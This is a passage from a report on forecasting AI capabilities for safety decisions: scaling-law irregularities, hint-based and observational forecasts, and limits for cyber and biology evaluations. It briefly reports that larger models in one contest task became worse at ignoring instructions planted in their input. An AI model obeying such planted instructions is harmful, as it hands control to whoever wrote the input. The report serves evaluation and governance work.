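The other 28 tasks form five groups. As loss improved, scores got worse in the first group, rose and fell in the second, improved with a lot of noise in the third, and showed no trend in the fourth. In the fifth, called breakthrough scaling, scores followed an S-shaped curve.

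The 39% depends partly on judgment, because the paper gives no numerical cutoff for a good fit, and another reader might classify some borderline tasks differently. The paper also counts S-shaped curves as irregular, although the two-step forecasts used for Llama 3 and OLMo assume that shape. A forecaster could fit an S-curve to some of the 28 irregular tasks if the ladder reached the rising part of the curve. A close fit also doesn't guarantee a good prediction, as the HellaSwag forecast described earlier shows.

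A good fit in one setting may also disappear in another. Researchers comparing models trained on different data have to measure loss on some common text, and the choice of text can change the result. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another open dataset, fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training data looked better.

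Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared these results with those of a second group, Magnusson and colleagues, who had tested ten of the same tasks on models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first set but followed a clean trend in the second. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first set, probably because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho dropped another task, SIQA, after discovering that the testing software had marked wrong answers as correct. At least some irregular curves may therefore result from how the models were tested rather than from the models themselves.

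Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of results may share biases they have missed. They say scaling laws for tasks are unreliable "under current practice", and that better methods of measuring and fitting could change this. A year later, in their work on small-scale experiments, they added a possible cause: the loss's tuning problems also affect task scores, and compound over several training stages and many tests. They proposed relying instead on the correspondence between loss and ability described earlier, but still held that better metrics only reduce the irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also names the variety of curves as a major obstacle to forecasting.

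### Abilities that depend on luck

All of these counts are made as if every model of a given size would get the same score. But the score also depends on chance, because the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data. Most ladders have only one model per size, so they can't show how much the score varies.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, apart from a sudden change when the models first became large enough to learn the task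 at all. A researcher who trained only one model per size could have seen either smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

Repeating the experiment with large language models would cost too much, so the authors took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it. They did this 80 times, using data that was 10% MMLU questions and the rest news text. One group of models scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run ended around the guessing rate or higher. Much of this jump comes from learning the test's format, which matters less to a safety team than learning how to find a software flaw. But all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the jump, because the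 smaller models' loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups.

Their training losses formed a smooth distribution with a single peak across the 80 runs, so a developer could not have used an accurate forecast of training loss to predict which group a particular model would join.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of open models with ten runs, each from a different seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated string of digits, while all ten runs learned to do so at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Within a run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive saved copies of the model.

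They traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, most of the ability appeared. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the tasks were very simple and each was tested mainly on a single example.

A developer trains its largest model once, so it needs a forecast of both the chance that the run succeeds and the score if it does. In both studies, success on a given task became more reliable as models grew, which suggests that luck matters little for abilities that a model is easily large enough to learn. Luck could still matter for a harder ability that the new model is only just large enough to learn. Neither study tested models anywhere near the frontier, so the size of the effect in frontier models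 is unknown.

### Scores that fall, and then rise again

A forecast based on smaller models can also get the direction of change wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after checking them on models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations, including private models that the contestants could not test. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typing error. Small models usually copied the sentence exactly, while larger ones more often corrected the error. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the instruction they are given.

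Contestants were looking for inverse scaling, so 11 in 99 is not an estimate of how common it is. Wei's team listed five of 210 BIG-bench tasks on which performance got worse with scale. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) counts individual problems instead of tasks. On 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, or 7.7%, models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The share ranged from 3.9% to 11.3% across benchmarks. The researchers picked out these problems after seeing the scores, so some would be included by chance.

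More scale often reversed the decline. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models on the 11 prize-winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped on three of those four and flat on the other.

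They suggest that these tasks contain a distracting easier task that looks like the real one, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models do the real one. They did not test this explanation, and on several tasks the largest model was still near chance or no better than the smallest. Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation for some U-shaped curves. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, while the average among the successful runs kept rising.

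Scores can also improve at first and then get worse as models grow. This happened on one of the contest's tasks, which tested whether a model would ignore instructions planted in its input. A developer that had tested only its small models would have been too confident that its larger ones would ignore such instructions.

### Applying these rates to danger tests

None of these percentages is the probability that the next model will have an unexpected dangerous ability. The tasks were either those that BIG-bench's contributors happened to submit or 46 benchmarks that were convenient to run, and a different mix of tasks would have given different rates for the same models.

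The models were also small by current standards: the largest PaLM model used $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, probably less than a fortieth of the compute of today's biggest runs. Larger models now do well on many of the tasks that were flat in 2022, so developers can no longer learn much from those tasks about jumps at the frontier. However, tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the flat tasks more than the others. A test is useful for an inability argument because current models fail it, and with PaLM, scores rose within one generation on nearly half of the tasks that earlier models had failed.

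Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than results on single tasks. Schaeffer and his co-authors noted in 2024 that Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks, and the 39% figure comes from those results. Both findings can be true of the same models, since a jump in one task barely changes the average. If one task out of 46 goes from 0% to 60%, the average rises by 1.3 points. A developer deciding whether it needs a safeguards argument for cyberattacks cares about one such task, and a good forecast of general ability could miss a jump in it.

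Tests such as the capture-the-flag exercises described earlier are pass or fail and require many correct steps, so some jumps in their results will probably come from the scoring. These jumps are easier to forecast, because models may be getting better at the individual steps before any attempt succeeds. But small models that never pass score zero whether or not they are improving, so a developer has to measure something finer than the pass rate to detect progress.

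## Can an ability be forecast while small models still score near zero?

Researchers have forecast such abilities on some benchmarks. In the best result so far, from November 2026, they used models that could solve almost none of a set of maths problems to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score. Nobody appears to have published a similar forecast for a cyberattack or biology test.

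### What a row of zeros leaves open

Suppose one model solves a kind of problem once in ten thousand attempts and a larger model solves it once in a thousand. On a test of 100 problems with one attempt at each, both will usually score zero, although the larger model succeeds ten times as often. This is why the smaller Delphi models' scores on GSM8K could not determine where the S-curve would rise.

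Curve-fitting software will produce a forecast even from near-zero scores, but the forecast can be far off. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, where both score below 1%. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues cited a claim that nobody could reliably predict how performance on a task would scale until some model had done better than chance.

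### Very many attempts

Sampling many answers to each problem can reveal low success rates. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled until one or two answers were correct, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000. If a model needs $K$ attempts to get $r$ correct answers, its estimated success rate is $r/K$.

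They derived a formula for the success rate from the scaling law for loss. It has the same form as the one Krajewski's team later fitted to benchmark scores, but uses the number of parameters instead of compute.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller models to predict the performance of the largest. On the HumanEval programming problems, the largest model in the first series succeeded in 5.99% of attempts. A curve fitted to the average over all problems predicted 6.55%. Fitting each problem separately, while also using the loss on correct answers for problems that were too hard, predicted 5.99%. The same method was less accurate on naming films from emojis, predicting 0.31% when the true rate was 0.26%. These are short extrapolations, since the target had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest model and used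 about 2.6 times the compute.

The formula also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight more tasks in which a model must learn an unnatural pattern from four examples. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

They also proved that if each step of a multi-step task follows the formula, the task should show the opposite pattern, with fast progress while the easy steps improve and slower progress as the hardest steps hold the model back. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. Their only evidence is that a curve based on this idea fits well. The possibility still matters for safety, because studying small models would then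 reveal little about the mechanism that the large model ends up using.

Sampling on this scale suits short programs that a computer can check, but not multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds so often that it hides slight improvements. It is also very expensive for agents. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of one run of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-range test at $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million. Small models are cheaper to run, but few developers would pay even $3 million to test one task.

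Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reduce the compute needed by giving harder problems a larger share of the samples and extrapolating to larger numbers of attempts. They forecast the results of more attempts by the same model, so a developer would still need a scaling law to forecast a larger model's results.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

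Another approach is to train the small models on the task until they can do some of it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models start to improve at an earlier point in pretraining than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning data they used, the earlier the improvement began. They described the pretraining loss at which it begins as

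$$L^*(n) = k(\log n)^{\gamma} + c,$$

where $n$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are fitted. To forecast the ordinary, prompted ability, they extrapolated $n$ down to the handful of examples in the prompt.

They fitted this to saved copies of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the later copies to find out how early the forecast would have worked. It worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

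An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in scale. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, they predicted that models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because doing so would have required a larger model trained on the same data.

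The method predicts where an ability starts to appear, but not how quickly it will improve afterwards. This still helps a developer relying on an inability argument, because the argument begins to weaken at that point. The earlier improvement under fine-tuning also matters if attackers will be able to fine-tune the model. The developer should then plan for the point at which a fine-tuned model can do the task, which a forecast for prompted models would place too late.

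Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They compare their forecasts, which reach models trained with about four times the compute, with the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. They call for more progress before anyone relies on such forecasts where the stakes are high.

### Learning from other training runs

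Two methods from early 2026 drop the assumption that average loss predicts each score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents a small neural network that learns how benchmark scores change. It was trained on data from 144 past runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, scored on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, the network uses the model's scores over the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 words of ordinary text.

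The network's average error over the remaining 80% was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to loss, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true later loss. Unlike most scaling-law forecasts, each of the network's forecasts includes a range, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from switching to a network that learns from the earlier scores, and only a tenth came from the word probabilities. The method therefore helps little when scores are near zero, because the earlier scores are all alike. It also needs a fifth of the training run it is predicting to be complete, so it can give a developer warning only once training is under way. The researchers tested it only on classification tasks.

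*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* offers a more direct way to get a signal from models that score near zero. The method feeds an expert's solution through the model and records how well the model predicts each token. One measure is whether the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still partly predict the expert's solution, and larger or better-trained models predict it more accurately.

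The paper's strongest evidence that its method works with very weak models comes from a test of choosing training data. The method used models with as few as 4 million parameters to compare 25 datasets, and it was right more than 85% of the time about which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Reaching the same accuracy with the small models' own benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

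The paper also reports forecasts of actual scores, including the HellaSwag result mentioned earlier. Across ten benchmarks, forecasts based on the expert solutions had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for those based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute. But they were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and all ten forecasts extended a single training run. The researchers did not test whether the same curves hold from small models to large ones.

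### Hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues do extrapolate from small models to large ones. They make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount, called the hint level $H$, with $H=0$ meaning the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- In truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. At $H=0.3$ the model sees the first 30%.
- In masking, the prompt includes the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At $H=0.3$ the model sees 30% of the words.
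- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps choose each token. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. The method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to the small model's own, so at high values the teacher makes almost every choice.

The researchers remove the final answer from the worked solutions, so that the model can't just copy it.

Their main test used 256 GSM8K problems and the Delphi ladder of models, at twelve compute budgets from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ operations scored 2% or less. When they revealed half the words of each solution, every model from $9\times10^{18}$ operations up scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better.

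Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted one formula to all the small models at all hint levels:

$$\text{score}(C,H)=\max\left\{F,\;B+(A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\right\}.$$

$\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the usual S-curve, scaled to rise from $B$ to $A$. $F$ is a floor for models too weak to show any progress. The three $\beta$ values determine where the curve rises and how much compute and hints each contribute.

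The formula works because hints and compute enter the same sum, so a hint can substitute for extra compute. Suppose $\beta_1=1.5$ and $\beta_2=6$. A hint level of 0.5 adds 3 to the sum, as much as two tenfold increases in compute. A model trained with $10^{20}$ operations would then score as well with the hint as a model trained with $10^{22}$ would without it. Small models with hints provide scores along the rising part of the curve, and the developer sets $H$ to zero to forecast the large model's score on the real test.

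### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict the score of the $10^{23}$-operation model from models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to $10^{22}$ operations barely improved it.

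The paper's abstract reports those two fits, but its opening illustration shows the ordinary curve overshooting. That curve was fitted to only the three smallest models, the largest of which had 5,600 times less compute than the target. The abstract and the illustration are both correct, because with scores this close to zero, adding or removing a few models can turn a forecast that is much too high into one that is much too low. The hinted forecasts were far steadier. Over nine fits, each using a different number of small models, their average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

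That steadiness depended on training several models at most budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged results over three random seeds at every budget except the largest. When they used only the original seed at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. A developer that wants forecasts this good has to train about three times as many small models, although these use little compute compared with the main run.

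They also tested four families of post-trained models, three from Qwen and one from Google's Gemma, on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They mainly used masking and truncation, which need no teacher, and averaged the two forecasts. The average beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, including those on Delphi. In the Qwen2.5 case where the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100%, the average was wrong by 3 points. Across all families and benchmarks, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

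The hinted forecast is a large advance on 2023. It extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 in compute and predicted a score. Hu and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 2.6, while Snell and colleagues extrapolated by about 4 and predicted only the point at which an ability starts to appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered the same range as the hinted forecast, but it relied on problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The hinted result comes from only one large model, trained once and tested on primary-school mathematics. The largest runs today use about a thousand times more compute than that model did.

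### When hints don't help

Some hints carry no information. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a hint that simply hands over the right answer with probability $H$. A model that scores $a$ without help then scores

$$H+(1-H)\,a.$$

If $a$ is zero for every small model, they all score exactly $H$, and the developer learns nothing about which is better. A useful hint must leave part of the task to the model, so that models that score the same without the hint score differently with it.

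Very weak models may score low even when the prompt contains the entire solution apart from the answer. Delphi models below $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12% with truncation in that case. In extrapolations of more than tenfold on the Delphi ladder, forecasts from masking alone were well below the true score, and forecasts from truncation alone were well above it. Averaging the two worked well because their errors roughly cancelled, but the errors may not cancel on another task.

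Logit mixing avoids the problem but needs a teacher that is better at the task and splits text into the same tokens. On Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt, so a teacher can be smaller than the model whose score it helps predict. A company at the frontier might have no stronger outside model, but it could try giving the solution to its own previous model. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested teachers from the same family and got poor forecasts, partly because the teachers wrote unnatural solutions that referred to the hint. With Qwen2.5, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level because they favored particular tokens less strongly, so the teacher determined the output more often.

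All three methods also need a worked solution to every problem. For the harder exams, frontier models wrote the solutions. The researchers kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, in part because they needed a correct solution to each. A developer could not use these methods for a task that no person or model has solved.

The main set of 19 comparisons leaves out cases in which every model scored zero, because van Adrichem and colleagues consider these trivial to predict. A developer can't leave them out, since it doesn't know before training whether the large model will also score zero. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about false alarms, which would lead a developer to prepare safeguards it doesn't need.

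### Agents, cyberattacks and biology

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hinting on safety evaluations. They suggest that for agents, a hint could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish.

A month earlier, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA had done something similar in *Before They Can Solve*. They wanted to know which base models would become good coding agents after post-training. Base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, because they can't yet operate the tools. The researchers took successful runs by frontier models and reran the tests after every code change to find the step at which the tests first passed. They then gave each base model everything up to that step and measured how likely it was to take the right action. In other versions, the model chose among four candidate actions or wrote its own.

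Across ten base models, the resulting rankings closely matched the rankings on SWE-bench Verified after post-training, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, had a correlation of −0.39, so ranking the models by it would have been misleading. Yu and colleagues also cover post-training, which most forecasts in this field leave out. But they rank models that are already pretrained, and a developer can't tell from a ranking whether the best model will cross a threshold.

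The work that covers cyber and biology does not test whether an ability can be forecast while small models still score near zero. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calibrates evaluation methods on older models and uses them to estimate the abilities of models from the following half-year, in cyber among other fields. Its best method, in which AI judges compare models in pairs, worked best on coding and cyber, but it can only be used once the newer model exists. The method also underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which broke with the pattern of earlier models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a new model's benchmark scores to estimate how much it would help people cause biological or cyber harm, which also requires a finished model.

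A developer could try hinting on cyber tasks now, because capture-the-flag exercises usually have known solutions and a computer can check whether the model found the hidden string. Hinting would be harder in biology, because worked solutions to the most worrying tasks would be usable protocols for making a weapon, and checking a model's answer could require laboratory work.

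## Can other developers' published models be used to make the forecast?

A developer without a ladder, or a reviewer who isn't allowed to see one, can fit curves to models that others have published. This works well for estimating how an existing model would do on a test it hasn't taken. It is less reliable for a model that doesn't exist yet, because public data can't show how capable a new training recipe will make a model for a given amount of compute.

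### From a table of scores to a forecast

Models from different companies don't fall on a single curve of score against training compute. Phi-2, a small model trained on synthetic text, scored 58% on MMLU, while MPT-30B scored 48% with eight times as much compute.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes a way around this. It starts with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests. A family, such as Llama 2, is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes.

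Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the scores in the table are partly redundant. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum is roughly an average of all the tests and explains nearly 80% of the variation. The second mostly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together, the three explain about 97% of the variation.

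Two equations then connect compute to a new task. For a model $m$ in family $f$, with factors $S_m$ and training compute $C_m$,

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha).$$

The first equation describes how efficiently a family turns compute into ability, so $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families. The second is the usual S-curve and is the same for every family. It doesn't include compute, so researchers can use it for models like GPT-4, whose training compute is not public.

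In an invented example with a single factor $S$, family A follows $S = \log_{10}(C/10^{22})$, and family B's $S$ is 0.5 higher at every level of compute $C$. Four published models fit the curve $\text{score} = \sigma(2S - 4)$.

| Model | Compute | $S$ | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | $10^{22}$ | 0 | 2% |
| B, small | $10^{22}$ | 0.5 | 5% |
| A, large | $10^{23}$ | 1.0 | 12% |
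| B, large | $10^{23}$ | 1.5 | 27% |
| B, planned | $10^{24}$ | 2.5 | 73% (forecast) |

B's developer can use all four models to fit the S-curve, but it needs its own two to estimate its efficiency. If a change of recipe made the extra 0.25 instead of 0.5, the planned model would score 62%. If the extra were 0.75, it would score 82%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions. They tested how well a model's score on one task can be predicted from its scores on others, but not how well a future recipe's efficiency can be predicted.

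### Predictions for stronger models

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tests included four BIG-bench tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The three factors predicted scores much more accurately than compute did. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves.

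They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas' predictions were reasonably accurate, though somewhat off for GSM8K when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

For agents, Ruan and colleagues used the overall scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that take many steps. They held out the top tenth of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Curves fitted to models that scored more than 10 points lower predicted the held-out models' scores well, and programming ability contributed heavily to the predictions. But one or two models are a weak test. When they held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a developer relying on an inability argument.

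*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models. Its table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the cells filled, and two factors were enough to predict the missing scores. The paper also predicted the scores of 27 models released between early 2025 and GPT-5.1, using older models and a few of each model's own results. The median error was 9.2 points with one known result, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The figures for five and ten are too low because they include the known results as predictions with zero error.

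Predictions also get worse when a company's models differ from everyone else's. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) left out one laboratory at a time and predicted its models' performance from the other laboratories' models. The average error was 9.2%, ranging from 6.5% for OpenAI to 12.4% for Anthropic.

### General ability and particular skills

Before Ruan's team, Owen (2024) fitted S-curves of score against compute to published models from different families. Like Gadre and colleagues, he found average scores over many tasks easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes observational scaling laws as the same kind of S-curve, with ability factors in place of scale.

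Ruan and colleagues similarly found that compute predicted performance on single emergent tasks poorly, but predicted the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, reasonably well. They suggest that averaging removes noise.

Another explanation is that compute mainly improves general ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates a general factor from skills specific to each benchmark, and finds that the general factor rises steadily with model size while several of the specific skills barely change. A benchmark's score can therefore improve with scale even if the skill it is named after does not. Cyber ability may also be partly separate from general ability. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym is among the tests that depend most on the second factor, which reflects types of skill rather than overall strength.

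Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how far a single number can go. They gave each of 179 models an ability $A_m$, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, so that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(A_m - D_b)\big).$$

They used no compute data. They then compared the abilities with time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

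Even so, small errors in ability matter. An error of 0.1 changes the time horizon by about 45% under their formula, and the ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 of each other. The single number also doesn't capture specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

### How high post-training can reach

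Models pretrained with the same amount of compute can score very differently after post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the upper end of that range. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own, on six benchmarks, and fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as much as a model the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

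At $10^{24}$ operations, this boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

A boundary is more useful than an average for choosing a safety argument. The average includes many models with poor post-training, whereas an inability argument depends on the most a model can do. Suppose a developer needs safeguards for any model that can reach 50% on some test. If the average model at the planned compute scores 35% and the boundary is 55%, a developer who relied on the average would wrongly prepare an inability argument.

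The single best score would be a poor guide too. It tends to rise as people train more models, even if their methods don't improve, and it may come from a model that was trained on the test questions. A 98% boundary is less sensitive to both problems, and anyone can check it by counting how many later models score above it.

Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to models released in one period and checked it against those released in the next, with data up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Because only 2% of models were expected to exceed the curve, a miss of 2 points can mean that twice as many did. The S-curve's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

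The boundary moved most on hard mathematics, and to a lesser extent on instruction following. In a separate estimate for models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data, which runs to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases may come from training small models on more data, because the estimate holds model size fixed but not training compute.

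Mathematics and instruction following are also the areas where post-training improves performance most. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the boundary. Agentic hacking is probably more like mathematics, because base models can't yet operate the tools. A boundary fitted to last year's models could therefore soon be too low for hacking.

The study also does not show that the curve can be extended to larger runs. Zhang and colleagues tested it only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, but a developer planning a record-sized run has to forecast beyond that range.

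### Missing compute, practised tests and new arrivals

Fitting a boundary requires knowing the training compute of every model in the data, and many frontier developers don't publish it. Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have a published parameter count, which is one of the two numbers needed for a rough estimate of compute.

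Zhang's boundaries therefore come mainly from open models, many of them small ones that outsiders have fine-tuned. If a frontier company's post-training is better than almost everything in that group, its models will score above the boundary. In a smaller check on frontier models, scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose with compute, but scores on hard mathematics and a mock AIME exam showed no such pattern.

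Training on tasks that resemble the test also distorts the fit. One model in the data, built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on hard mathematics, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they cite the case as a reason to avoid fitting the maximum.

A 98% boundary can tolerate one model trained on questions similar to the test's, but not a whole generation of such models. Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of training by checking whether models released after the AIME 2025 exam did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test predicted. They found no clear evidence, though they couldn't rule out a modest effect. If public scores are inflated, a forecast based on them will overstate what a model can do on a private test of dangerous capabilities.

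A single new model can also change the fit. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to estimate the time horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 from their published benchmark scores. The forecaster added four benchmarks to Ho's approach and used eight models to relate ability to time horizon. At first, the estimate for Opus was far higher than the one for Codex, largely because Opus had a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test.

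Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added the model to the fit, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, rose. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model's scores had changed. Difficulty estimates are especially likely to shift for new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and their difficulty is still uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks.

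Dated forecasts of the frontier that rely on these indices inherit the problem.

### Checks without access to the ladder

Suppose a regulator knows the planned compute and the developer's forecast scores, but can't see the ladder. The regulator can first compare the forecast with the public boundary. If the developer forecasts 30% on a test where other models with that much compute have reached 54%, it should have to explain why it expects its model to be so much weaker.

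The regulator can also estimate results on its own private test, such as a cyber test. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, so the regulator could run its test on a dozen open models and fit a curve that predicts the private score from their public scores. It could then use that curve to turn the developer's forecasts for public benchmarks into a forecast for the private test. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to put a range around such predictions.

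The reviewer could convert task difficulty into human working time to make the result easier to interpret. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated difficulty from which models solved which tasks, and found that it explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time on METR's tasks. They applied the same scale to Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, but had to leave out exercises that no model had solved because the method can't reliably estimate their difficulty. A safety team may care most about these exercises.

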